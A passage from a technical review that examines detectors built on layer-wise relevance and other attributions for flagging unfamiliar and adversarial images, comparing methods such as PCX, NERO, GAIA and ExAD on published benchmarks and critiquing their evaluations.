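Familiar inputs should have a high energy score. For the stop-sign logits of 6, 3 and 1, the score is about 6.05, so it mostly reflects the largest logit. The next table shows the average AUROC over three networks and four unfamiliar datasets. PCX used the last convolutional layer, with one prototype per class. One version measured the likelihood, and the other measured the Euclidean distance to the prototype.

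| Training data | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance of activations | PCX, distance | PCX, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 92.0% | 87.4% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 85.5% | 89.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet, first 50 classes | 95.9% | 99.6% | 84.3% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

PCX's large lead over the energy score on CUB-200 comes mostly from one network, EfficientNet-B0, where the energy score had an AUROC of only 47.7% for scenes from the LSUN collection and 63.9% for textures. Without that network, PCX averages 98.5% and the energy score 95.7%, which reduces the lead from 11 points to 3. On CIFAR-10, PCX was slightly ahead on VGG-16, at 93.4% to 92.7%, and behind on the other two networks.

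The ImageNet test was too easy to show differences between the methods, since even softmax confidence scored 95.9%. The first 50 classes are all fish, birds, amphibians and reptiles, while most of the unfamiliar images showed scenes or textures.

PCX and the energy score can disagree partly because Dreyer and colleagues divide each relevance vector by the sum of its absolute values. The vectors (3, −1) and (6, −2) both become (0.75, −0.25), although their logits are 2 and 4. PCX therefore uses the features' relative contributions and discards the size of the logit, which largely determines the energy score. The two scores might work well together, since each uses information the other lacks.

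Modelling the spread of relevance values helped less on CUB-200 than on CIFAR-10. The version of PCX that uses only Euclidean distance already reached 97.1% on CUB-200, while the likelihood added more than 6 points on CIFAR-10. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and a layer with 512 channels has more than 131,000 distinct variances and covariances to estimate. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates become unstable when data are scarce.

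These results also don't show that relevance works better than activations on unfamiliar datasets. PCX scored far higher than the Mahalanobis distance, which used activations from the same layer, but the two methods also differ in how they model classes. The Mahalanobis detector in its usual form estimates one covariance for all classes together and measures the distance to the nearest class, while PCX estimates a covariance for each class and uses the predicted class. The Mahalanobis results also varied widely on CUB-200, from 96.9% down to 16.9%. At 16.9%, the detector usually rated the unfamiliar images as more normal than the birds. A fair comparison would fit the PCX mixture to activations and test it on the same datasets.

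### NERO on images of the gut

NERO, the detector that Chhetri and colleagues developed for gut images, uses the last hidden layer and combines three quantities:

score = (min_c ‖r − μ_c‖ + λ · |r_bias|) · Σ_(j in B) |f_j|

The first quantity in NERO is the distance between the input's relevance vector *r* and the nearest class average *μ_c*. Before measuring it, NERO uses principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which relevance varies most. The second is the relevance of the biases, *r_bias*, scaled by a factor *λ* so that its average over the training set matches that of the distance. The third is the sum of the normalised activations *f_j* over *B*, the set of *k* neurons with the least relevance. It should pick up features that the network barely used for its answer.

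The classifiers learned only healthy findings, three classes in the Kvasir-v2 collection and 11 in GastroVision, and the detectors had to flag the remaining images, mostly of disease. Chhetri and colleagues compared NERO with ten other methods on ResNet-18 and on DeiT-S, a small image transformer:

| Network and data | NERO, AUROC | Best competitor, AUROC | NERO, FPR95 | Best competitor, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
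| ResNet-18, Kvasir-v2 | 90.8% | ODIN, 91.8% | 28.8% | ODIN, 35.4% |
| ResNet-18, GastroVision | 76.0% | NECO, 79.8% | 74.3% | NECO, 71.6% |
| DeiT-S, Kvasir-v2 | 92.7% | Mahalanobis, 94.5% | 19.0% | Mahalanobis, 21.9% |
| DeiT-S, GastroVision | 82.0% | NECO, 77.0% | 76.7% | ViM, 78.4% |

ODIN rescales the logits and changes the image slightly before computing the confidence. NECO measures how much of an activation vector lies along the main directions of the training data. ViM, described earlier, combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the activations are.

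NERO had the best FPR95 in three of the four settings but the best AUROC in only one. Its main strength is that it was always among the top three by AUROC. By contrast, the Mahalanobis distance was the best method for DeiT-S on Kvasir-v2 but one of the worst for ResNet-18 on GastroVision, at 65.9%.

None of the methods worked well on GastroVision. Whichever class counts as positive, an FPR95 of about 75% would be unacceptable in a clinic.

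The comparison probably favours NERO a little. Chhetri and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that NERO works well when *B* contains 40% to 60% of the neurons, and that they reported the best value of *k*. A hospital couldn't choose *k* this way, because it wouldn't have labelled examples of the unfamiliar findings in advance.

### What NERO's relevance may be measuring

NERO's relevance has a different meaning depending on where the backward pass starts. Chhetri and colleagues call the starting values only "network predictions", which could mean logits or probabilities. With logits, as noted earlier, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, and the bias relevance is the same for every image:

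r_j = a_j · Σ_c w_jc

r_bias = Σ_c b_c

Each neuron's constant, the sum of its weights to all the classes, is a poor indicator of what the neuron does. A neuron with a weight of 2 to "healthy stomach" and −2 to "healthy colon" separates the two classes well, but its relevance is always zero.

The sum may not even reflect what the network has learned. For each training image, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to *w_jc* is *a_j · (p_c − t_c)*, where *p_c* is the probability of class *c* and *t_c* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both *p_c* and *t_c* add up to 1 over the classes, so the gradients cancel in the sum. Under plain gradient descent, the sum of a neuron's weights would therefore keep its starting value. (Chhetri and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's steps separately, so the cancellation would not be exact.)

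A constant bias relevance can't separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones by itself, but it could still change NERO's results, because the score multiplies the sum of the distance and the bias term by the total activation of the least relevant neurons. Suppose image A has a distance of 1 and an activation total of 3, and image B has a distance of 2 and a total of 1.6. Without the bias term, their scores are 3 and 3.2, so B looks more unusual. If the average training distance is 1.5, the bias term would be 1.5 for every image. The scores then become 7.5 and 5.6, so A looks more unusual.

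The second possibility is that the backward pass starts from probabilities:

r_j = a_j · Σ_c w_jc · p_c / z_c

r_bias = Σ_c b_c · p_c / z_c

The relevances of the neurons and the biases now add up to 1. If one class *c* has nearly all the probability, neuron *j* gets about *a_j w_jc / z_c*, its share of the winning logit, and the biases get about *b_c / z_c*. The bias relevance then rises as the logit falls. With biases of 0.1 and the stop-sign logits of 6, 3 and 1, it is 0.018, and halving all the logits raises it to 0.050. In this case, the bias term would mostly detect low logits indirectly, while simpler detectors measure them directly. It would also be sensitive to any logit close to zero, because LRP-0 divides by the logits.

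Probabilities are the more likely starting point, because Chhetri and colleagues report that the bias relevance helps to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They later weakened this claim, from "strong discriminative power" in an early version of their paper to "discriminative signals" in the published one. In their reply to reviewers, they said that the bias relevance was no better than the relevance of the neurons. They also reported that including the bias term consistently improved NERO, mainly by lowering FPR95, and promised to publish the comparison. The final paper omits that comparison and doesn't show how well the relevance distance works without the activation total, so readers can't tell how much each part contributes.

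### GAIA: counting gradients that are zero

Some detectors use explanations without using LRP. *Heatmap Based Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) trains a second network to draw heatmaps of how an unfamiliar image differs from the closest familiar one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, use the gradient of the class score with respect to the neurons in hidden layers. They noticed that for familiar images, many of these gradients are exactly zero, while unfamiliar images have far fewer zeros. Their first detector, GAIA-Z, computes the share *d* of positions with a nonzero gradient in each channel and combines the channels:

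score = √(Σ d²)

For example, with two channels of four positions each, a familiar image might have one nonzero gradient in the first channel and none in the second. The shares are then 0.25 and 0, and the score is 0.25. An unfamiliar image might have three nonzero gradients in the first channel and two in the second, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.5 and the score is 0.90.

The zero-gradient signal that GAIA-Z uses is closely related to relevance. On a ReLU network, LRP-0 relevance is activation times gradient, so a neuron with a zero gradient gets no relevance. An image with fewer zero gradients can therefore spread its relevance over more neurons. But GAIA-Z counts a gradient of 0.0001 the same as one of 5, and it needs no model of what is normal for each class.

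The second detector, GAIA-A, averages the gradients within each channel, much as Grad-CAM does. Unfamiliar images tend to produce more extreme averages. GAIA-A considers all the classes together rather than only the predicted one, and it divides the averages for inner layers by the square root of the average gradient at the last feature map. The table shows each detector's average AUROC over several unfamiliar datasets:

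| Training data and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 99.3% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 96.7% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 94.9% | 86.4% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 90.3% | 93.4% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 86.9% | 91.9% | 93.4% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet34, GAIA-Z had an FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 26.4% for the best competing method. On ImageNet, both versions of GAIA performed worse than ASH, a method that removes most of a layer's activations before computing the logits. However, ASH needs careful tuning, while GAIA has no settings to tune.

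GAIA-Z's performance varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet, it reached 97.9% for textures but only 84.2% for photographs of plants and animals. For the WideResNet40 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 73.4% on TinyImageNet images, below the 77.8% for softmax confidence.

GAIA also performs worse on vision transformers. Chen and colleagues blame the way these networks encode the position of image patches, which makes attribution harder. GAIA-Z may have a simpler problem. It counts zero gradients, and vision transformers usually have a smooth activation function whose slope is almost never exactly zero, so there may be hardly any to count. NERO avoids the problem because it uses only the last layer, which is an ordinary linear layer in both kinds of network.

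### An independent test with ink and colour charts

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared 40 detectors, including PCX and GAIA-A. In their main test, a ResNet-18 learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The detectors then had to flag photographs that contained ink or a small colour chart. Anthony and colleagues trained the classifier 25 times and reported each detector's best setting. They also separated the objects by whether their colour resembled a lesion, as red ink does. These are the AUROCs for four of the detectors:

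| Detector | Charts, lesion-like colours | Charts, other colours | Ink, red | Ink, other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.7% | 95.4% | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| PCX | 95.2% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 64.8% |
| Softmax confidence | 57.5% | 55.4% | 69.8% | 68.7% |
| GAIA-A | 50.6% | 47.7% | 68.9% | 65.6% |

PCX was among the best of the 40 detectors on colour charts, but the Mahalanobis distance of activations was slightly better. On green, purple and black ink, PCX did worse than softmax confidence. GAIA-A was no better than guessing on the charts, although it had done well on CIFAR-10. Good results on standard datasets are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will handle a small foreign object in an otherwise normal picture.

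Most detectors found lesion-coloured objects more easily than others, even though the lesion-coloured ones look more like the training images. To rule out other differences between the photographs, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts, and the effect remained. They attribute it mainly to the way many detectors measure distance. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, gives less weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot. In the skin classifier, a foreign object's colour mostly changed the activations along such directions, so even a large change in colour added little to the distance. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors.

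PCX may have the same weakness, since its likelihood also gives less weight to directions with high variance. PCX's AUROC fell by an average of 5.8 points on objects with other colours, compared with 7.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance. These misses matter because the classifier itself did badly on some of the images, with accuracy 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink than on normal ones.

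### The choice of rule, starting point and layer

The rules that produce the best heatmaps aren't necessarily the best for detection. In the comparison by Dreyer and colleagues, the composite with z+ in the convolutional layers scored 5 to 15 points below plain LRP-ε, although such composites usually give cleaner heatmaps and locate objects more reliably. The lower score fits the finding that z+ relevance loses information about the decision as it passes down through the layers. LRP-ε keeps negative contributions, and summing the relevance within each channel may make its noise matter less.

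The choice of LRP rule matters less at the last hidden layer. LRP-ε with a small ε is almost the same as LRP-0 there, because relevance has passed through only one linear layer, but the z+ rule would still drop the evidence against a class. Chhetri and colleagues chose LRP-0 for this layer and consider LRP-γ and the αβ rule more suitable for lower layers.

The choice of which class outputs to explain can matter as much as the propagation rule. When Chen and colleagues used only the predicted class in GAIA-A on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 78.1%, compared with 91.9% for the full method. The full method also combines gradients from two parts of the network, so the choice of classes doesn't account for the whole difference. The result still suggests that PCX might miss useful information by explaining only the predicted class.

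Later layers are usually better for detection. Chen and colleagues divided their networks into four blocks of layers and measured the AUROC for each:

| Layers used | CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z | ImageNet, GAIA-A | ImageNet, GAIA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the pixels) | 67.1% | 61.3% | 49.6% |
| Block 2 | 86.7% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| Block 3 | 95.7% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| Block 4 | 98.8% | 91.9% | 86.9% |
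| All blocks | 99.3% | 90.9% | 86.0% |

Dreyer and colleagues also got better results from later layers. But no single layer is best for every kind of unfamiliar input. Anthony and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance varied widely between the layers of ResNet-18, and that ink colour had no visible effect at one layer. They cite earlier work in which the best layer for one kind of foreign object was the worst for another. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) addresses this problem for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its method computes a confidence score at every layer and learns how to choose among them, using some examples of unfamiliar images.

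### Limiting relevance during training

Instead of building a detector on relevance, one can train the network so that no single contribution dominates. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a few weights in the last layer usually supply most of a logit. An unfamiliar input that happens to activate the right neurons can therefore get a high score. They measure each weight's contribution as the amount by which the logit would fall if the weight were zero:

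contribution = a_j · w_jc

This equals the LRP-0 relevance of neuron *j* for class *c*. Xu and Yang cap every contribution, both during and after training, at a threshold estimated from the training data. Suppose a logit of 6 is the sum of contributions of 5, 0.5 and 0.5. A cap of 2 reduces the logit to 3, so the network has to learn to use more neurons to reach a high score. The detector is the energy score of the capped network.

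On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the cap raised the energy score's AUROC from 87.6% to 91.6% for images that resembled the training data and from 91.2% to 94.6% for more distant ones. As with GAIA, these large gains mostly disappeared on ImageNet. On a 200-class version of that dataset, the AUROC stayed at 82.5% for similar images and rose only from 90.9% to 91.5% for distant ones.

The measured performance of ASH, a competing detector, depends heavily on the test. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.4% in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. In the results that Xu and Yang took from the OpenOOD leaderboard, it was only 78.5% on distant images, compared with 90.7% for softmax confidence. The networks and some of the datasets differed, so a detector's lead over ASH in one paper can't be compared with a lead over ASH in the other.

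## Can relevance flag adversarial inputs?

Detectors based on relevance and other attributions have caught nearly all adversarial images in some tests on small image datasets when the attacker didn't know about the detector. An attacker who does know can get more images past it. The tests don't show whether LRP works better than other attribution methods, or whether a detector that used the image or the activations directly would do just as well.

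### A map that doesn't fit its label

Suppose an attacker slightly changes a photograph of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it a speed-limit sign. The picture still shows a red octagon with lettering, so its relevance map should look different from the maps of genuine speed-limit signs. The detector has to compare the map with those of the false class because the defender doesn't have the original photograph. Dieter and Zisgen couldn't tell maps of adversarial images from maps of the originals, but this doesn't rule out the idea, because a map that hardly changed would still look like a stop sign's map even though the image is labeled a speed-limit sign.

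In *Heat and Blur*, Brama and Grinshpoun (2020) found support for this in attacks on VGG19, a larger relative of VGG-16, using ImageNet photographs. Under deep Taylor decomposition, the pixels with the largest absolute relevance stayed on the true object, whichever class was being explained. To undo attacks, Brama and Grinshpoun blurred all but the strongest 5% of pixels and classified the image again. This reduced accuracy somewhat on clean images.

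Maps that are more sensitive to the class may be less useful for detecting adversarial inputs. Brama and Grinshpoun also tried variants of LRP that contrast the chosen class with the others. In three examples, the map shifted to parts of the image that resembled the false class. If that happens often, an adversarial image's map could look more like that of a genuine member of the false class, making the attack harder to detect.

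### ExAD: five methods, fifty detectors

The most detailed test of the idea is by Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ExAD*. Their detector combines five attribution methods:

- LRP, with the z+ rule and the bounded rule at the pixels
- pattern attribution, a relative of LRP that multiplies the weights in the backward pass by patterns learned from data
- guided backpropagation
- integrated gradients
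- gradient times input

They left out the plain gradient because it performed badly on their validation images.

ExAD has a separate detector for each combination of class and method, so a dataset with ten classes needs 50. When the classifier labels a new image "shirt", ExAD computes five maps for that label and passes each to the matching "shirt" detector. It flags the image if any of the five detectors raises an alarm.

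Vardhan and colleagues built two versions of ExAD. In ExAD-CNN, each detector is a small convolutional network trained on maps of genuine class members and maps of adversarial images with the same label. In ExAD-AE, each detector is an autoencoder trained only on maps of genuine class members, and it flags a map if the reconstruction error is too large.

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, also trained reconstruction networks only on explanations of clean images and tested them on the MNIST handwritten digits.

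Vardhan and colleagues set each autoencoder's threshold so that it flagged at most 0.2% of clean validation images. Five such detectors together can flag at most 1% of those images, even if no two flag the same one.

They tested ExAD on MNIST, on small grey pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, with six attacks and 100 images per attack. The attacker knew everything about the classifier but nothing about ExAD. False alarms are the share of correctly classified clean images that ExAD flagged:

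| Dataset | ExAD-CNN: attacks caught | ExAD-CNN: false alarms | ExAD-AE: attacks caught | ExAD-AE: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0.90% | 100% | 0.62% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 1.08% | 100% | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98–100% | 0.95% | 99–100% | 0.82% |

Three older detectors caught between 51% and 100% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on the detector and the attack, with false alarm rates of 4.3% to 5.4% on the test images. Vardhan and colleagues had set these detectors to flag at most 0.2% of validation images. The false alarm rates were more than 20 times that limit, which suggests that the older detectors were poorly calibrated in this comparison.

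ExAD-CNN did less well on attacks it was not trained on. After training on only one of the six attacks, it detected between 86% and 100% of the images from each of the others. ExAD-AE was not trained on any attacks, so its results are better evidence that the approach works on new attacks.

Two of the six attacks were unusually strong. They could change each pixel by up to 0.3, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, while Brama and Grinshpoun give 0.031 as a commonly used limit. Their strength can't explain the whole result, though, because ExAD also caught attacks that changed the images much less.

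### What ExAD may be recognising

Vardhan and colleagues' attacks always pushed an image into the next class on the list, so every adversarial image labelled 5 was really a 4, and every adversarial "pullover" was a pair of trousers. The attacks used to train ExAD-CNN seem to have followed the same pattern. If so, its "pullover" detectors may have needed only to recognise trousers, whose outline is probably still visible in a z+ map or in gradient times input.

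This explanation fits Vardhan and colleagues' observation that the abnormal maps seemed to depend more on the image's original class and the general type of attack than on the specific attack.

If ExAD catches attacks by recognising the true object, it is a kind of second classifier, which is a legitimate defence but might not need relevance maps. Training the same 50 detectors on the images themselves would test whether the maps are needed, but Vardhan and colleagues do not report doing this. MagNet, one of the older methods they tested, uses autoencoders on images but doesn't train a separate one for each class.

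### Does it have to be LRP?

The ExAD results don't show how much LRP contributes, because Vardhan and colleagues report only the combined result for attackers who don't know about the detector. *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (2023) describes a detector that relies on LRP alone. The detector keeps only the network connections with the highest relevance and computes three quantities from the resulting graph.

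Other attribution methods can also flag adversarial inputs. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed a SHAP value for each neuron in the last hidden layer and each class. Their CIFAR-10 network had 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image had a "signature" of 640 numbers. They trained a small neural network to separate the signatures of clean and adversarial images. This detector reached an AUROC of 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on MNIST. When they tested it on attacks left out of its training data, the figures were 96.5% and 97.3%.

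In one example, an attack made the network label a car as a cat. The signature kept part of the typical car pattern and gained part of the typical cat pattern. Relevance-based detectors are supposed to find cases like this, where the network reaches its answer in an unusual way.

In the last hidden layer, however, SHAP and LRP can be almost the same. If both explain the logit of class *c*, and SHAP compares each activation *a_j* with its average *ā_j*, the values for neuron *j* are:

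SHAP: w_jc · (a_j − ā_j)

LRP-0: w_jc · a_j

They differ only by a constant, which a detector can easily learn to account for. The 640 SHAP values are then also the 64 activations, shifted and multiplied by fixed weights. If Fidel and colleagues instead explained the probabilities, the values would differ more, but the activations would still determine them. Fidel and colleagues did not train the same detector on the activations, so their results don't show that SHAP helped.

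Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) use a simpler property of attributions, their spread. They set one pixel at a time to zero and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. They measure the spread of these values by the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles. This range was usually larger for adversarial images, possibly because attacks tend to move an image into a region where the network's output is unstable.

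The spread was less useful when the attacker aimed for high confidence. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each pixel affects neurons in the middle layers, where they expected signs of uncertainty to remain. Their full method, ML-LOO, combines the spreads in a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images. When it trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC was between 96.4% and 100% for four of the five networks. (The figures for the fifth are identical for two different sets of attacks, which looks like a copying error.)

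ML-LOO did much worse when the attack's confidence varied. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that produces the wrong answer:

| Training attacks | Test attacks | Mahalanobis distance of activations | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Mixed confidence | Mixed confidence | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| Mixed confidence | Low confidence | 64.1% | 71.1% |
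| Mixed confidence | High confidence | 96.6% | 98.8% |

The standard attack appears to be the same as the low-confidence attack. If so, ML-LOO's AUROC on that attack fell from 99.5% to 71.1% when only the training attacks changed. ML-LOO still outperformed the Mahalanobis distance in all four rows, but the two methods differ in both the kind of data they use and how they use it.

The best attribution method depends on the detector. Yang and colleagues got worse results from the spread of integrated gradients than from ML-LOO. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, found that the spread of the plain gradient separated clean from adversarial images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while integrated gradients did not give a significant difference. In ExAD, by contrast, integrated gradients performed well enough to be included in the detector, but the plain gradient did not.

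The direction of the effect can even change between datasets. When Bhusal and colleagues measured spread by the median distance from the median, they had to flag high values on MNIST and low values on CIFAR-10 to catch attacks. With suitable thresholds and a different measure of spread for each dataset, they caught over 93% of the attacks on both, but a defender couldn't simply transfer a threshold from one dataset to another.

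### Testing relevance with noise

Another approach is to add random noise to the image and see whether its relevance stays the same. Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothLRP*, average the relevance of each pixel *i* over *n* noisy copies of an image *x*:

mean_i = (1/n) Σ_k R_i(x + noise_k)

They used 50 copies. The averages give less noisy maps, but for detection Raulf and colleagues use the variance:

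variance_i = (1/n) Σ_k (R_i(x + noise_k) − mean_i)²

An image is suspicious if the variance, averaged over all its pixels, is high. Noise can have a large effect because LRP-0 relevance may jump when a neuron switches on, even if the output barely changes. Raulf and colleagues used LRP-ε with a tiny ε, which is nearly the same as LRP-0.

Researchers attacked 300 ImageNet photographs and got VGG-16 to misclassify 253 of them. A threshold chosen with 20 other images and their adversarial versions flagged 138 of the 253, or 55%. For each flagged image, they set the 1,000 pixels with the highest variance to white and repeated this until the predicted label changed. This restored the correct label for 44 images, or 17% of the successful attacks.

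Raulf and colleagues call these results preliminary. They don't report how many clean ImageNet photographs the threshold would flag, so the 55% can't be compared with ExAD's detection rates. They also found that the network's predictions varied more for noisy copies of adversarial images than for noisy copies of clean ones. Measuring that variation would be simpler and wouldn't require LRP.

### Steadier maps from Bayesian networks

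Unstable relevance can also cause false alarms. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much an attack changes an LRP map. They took the most relevant pixels before and after the attack, ranked by absolute relevance, and computed the share that stayed the same:

overlap = (number of pixels in both sets) / (number of pixels in one set)

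In ordinary networks, the maps changed a lot even when the attack failed to change the label. The overlap was about the same whether the attack failed or succeeded. A large change in the map is therefore poor evidence that an attack has succeeded. Vardhan and colleagues saw a related problem with ExAD when they added random noise to clean images. ExAD flagged more of these images as the noise increased.

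Carbone and colleagues got more stable maps from Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over many sets of weights that fit the training data, instead of a single set. They drew several sets, computed an LRP map for each and averaged the maps. In one MNIST example, an attack failed on both an ordinary and a Bayesian network. The overlap between the top 30% of pixels in the maps before and after the attack was 0.46 for the ordinary network and 0.68 for the Bayesian one. Two random maps would overlap by about 0.30.

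Their explanation is that training determines how a network's output changes between realistic images, but not how it changes in directions that lead away from them. Adversarial attacks exploit those directions. Networks with similar outputs on realistic images can respond differently to changes in those directions, so averaging over networks cancels much of the unwanted sensitivity. Carbone and colleagues prove that this sensitivity cancels completely for infinitely wide Bayesian networks with infinite training data.

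In the Bayesian networks, attacks that changed the probabilities more also tended to change the relevance map more. This could make relevance a better warning sign, but Carbone and colleagues did not build a detector to test it. The Bayesian networks' maps were clearly steadier on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only modestly so on CIFAR-10, which is harder. Carbone and colleagues left out ImageNet because Bayesian training would have required too much compute.

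### When the attacker knows about the detector

Bhusal and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate explanation maps, so an attacker who knows about a relevance-based detector may be able to fool it along with the classifier. Testing against such attackers is the most important test for a security tool, since many earlier detectors worked well only until attackers took them into account. Fidel and colleagues leave this test to future work, and Yang and colleagues do not report one.

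Vardhan and colleagues did test ExAD-CNN against an attacker who knew how it worked and targeted one of its five attribution methods. These are the average detection rates over the three datasets:

| Method the attacker targeted | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Pattern attribution | 88.6% |
| LRP | 90.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 91.6% |
| Gradient times input | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 99.7% |

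The lowest rate on a single dataset was 80.7%, on CIFAR-10 with pattern attribution as the target. In the main test, where ExAD-CNN had trained on all six attacks and the attacker didn't know about the detector, at most 2% of the images from any attack went undetected. When the attacker did know about it, that share rose to about 10% with LRP as the target, and to 19% in the worst case.

A detector based on a single method would have done far worse than the ensemble. The detectors for the targeted method caught few of the attacks, for example only 19.4% when the target was gradient times input. The ensemble did better because attacks that fooled one method often didn't fool the others.

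But LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution tended to fail together, and so did integrated gradients and gradient times input. When the attacker targeted LRP, for example, the guided backpropagation detectors caught only 17.8% of the images. Adding another method similar to LRP would therefore add little protection, and each added detector can raise more false alarms.

A detection rate of 90% may also offer less protection than it seems. If an attacker makes ten attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of evading detection, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Failed attempts would normally raise an alarm, but an attacker with a full copy of the detector can test inputs privately first.

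Vardhan and colleagues also tried to target all five methods at once, but failed. They take this as a sign that the ensemble makes such attacks considerably harder, but their attempts ran into practical problems, including too little graphics processor memory. They acknowledge that better attacks may succeed in future, so ExAD's results show how it performed against particular attacks and don't guarantee its security.

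### Small images and older networks

The best results come from images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels and networks that are small by current standards. The few tests on ImageNet photographs are less encouraging. Raulf and colleagues detected just over half of the attacks, and Bhusal and colleagues consider thresholds on the spread of attributions unsuitable for images that large.

Newer work has not filled this gap. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) still uses CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer network for its image tests, and it also tests two networks that detect malware. Its detector records which channels and neurons are active during the forward pass, links them by the network's weights and uses a second trained network to classify the resulting graph. It doesn't use relevance. When trained and tested on the same attack, the detector was over 96% accurate on CIFAR-10 for all six attacks,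 some of which could change pixels by as much as 0.3.

NeuroTrace is further evidence that a detector can find adversarial images from activations and weights without a backward pass. Ben Hmida and Khan compare it with another graph-based method but not with LRP, so their results don't show whether it works better than relevance-based detection. Relevance-based attack detectors still appear to be untested on large current models, including language models.

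## Does unusual relevance mean that the answer is wrong?

Unusual relevance means that the network reached its answer in a way that was rare among the training images. The answer can still be right, and the network can also make mistakes when its relevance is typical. Anomalies are rare in most settings, so most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if it catches most anomalies. Few researchers have tested directly whether relevance predicts errors, and their results are mixed.

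### Flagged but right, accepted but wrong

Dreyer and colleagues show four ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly but PCX, their prototype-based detector, flagged as outliers. One shows an ostrich behind a fence. Compared with the closest ostrich prototype, channels that respond to fences had more relevance and channels for the shape of the head had less. PCX correctly detected that the network had reached its answer in an unusual way, but the answer was still right.

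Another photograph shows a tiger cat asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern. Its closest prototype was a picture of a tiger, because ImageNet's training images for "tiger cat" include many tigers by mistake. The cat therefore looked unusual partly because of wrong labels. A real tiger that the network called a "tiger cat" would resemble the prototype and probably not be flagged.

Whether blur counts as abnormal depends on the class. PCX flagged a correctly classified, low-resolution image of an ambulance because a blur channel had high relevance, which it does not have in the ambulance prototype. But PCX did not flag the blurry scene that the network had wrongly labelled "Windsor tie", because two of the eight prototypes for that class rely heavily on blur.

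The result also depends on how many prototypes the user chooses. Some training images for "carton" show cats sitting in cartons. The network gave the "carton" class a high probability for these images, but PCX rated them as unlikely when it modelled the class with a single normal distribution. When it used eight prototypes, one of them represented cats in cartons. The same image can therefore change from unusual to ordinary while the network and its answer stay the same.

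### What a flag tells a reviewer

A flag is more useful if it comes with a reason. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* applies PCX to a network that finds cars in drone photographs of floods. In one photograph, the network mistook a window on a roof for a white car, and PCX flagged the detection. The reviewer sees the detection next to the closest prototype, along with the channels whose relevance differs between them, and sample images and a heatmap for each channel. Here, a channel the researchers call "white vehicle side windows" stood out, with far more relevance than in the prototype.

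From this, the reviewer knows to check whether there is a car around the window. For the ostrich, the same display would highlight the fence, and the reviewer could quickly dismiss the flag. A person has to look at the picture because the relevance values alone don't separate these two cases.

The channel names may be misleading. The car prototypes came from a layer in the network's stem, normally its first stage, where a channel processes only a few pixels at a time. Such a channel can hardly detect a whole car window, so the name may describe the sample images better than the feature itself.

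Prototypes can also help catch errors that look normal. The car detector had four prototypes: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group covered 11% of the training examples, and the researchers suggest warning the user whenever a new detection is closest to that prototype. A similar warning on the blur prototypes for "Windsor tie" could have caught that error, which PCX did not flag as unusual. However, someone would first have to inspect every prototype, and a network with 1,000 classes and eight prototypes per class has 8,000.

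The flood study is a pilot that presents individual examples of flagged detections. It does not report how many errors PCX catches or whether the explanations help reviewers decide.

### How many flags are right?

NERO, the detector for gut images, accepted 18.96% of anomalous images when set to accept 95% of normal ones, which means it falsely flagged the other 5%. This was its best FPR95, for the DeiT-S network on Kvasir-v2. Chhetri and colleagues don't state whether the figure is a share of the anomalous or the normal images, but it can be inferred from the image counts. The test had 5,000 anomalous images and 600 normal ones, and 18.96% of 5,000 is exactly 948, while 18.96% of 600 is 113.76. The other FPR95 figures for Kvasir-v2 also correspond to whole numbers out of 5,000.

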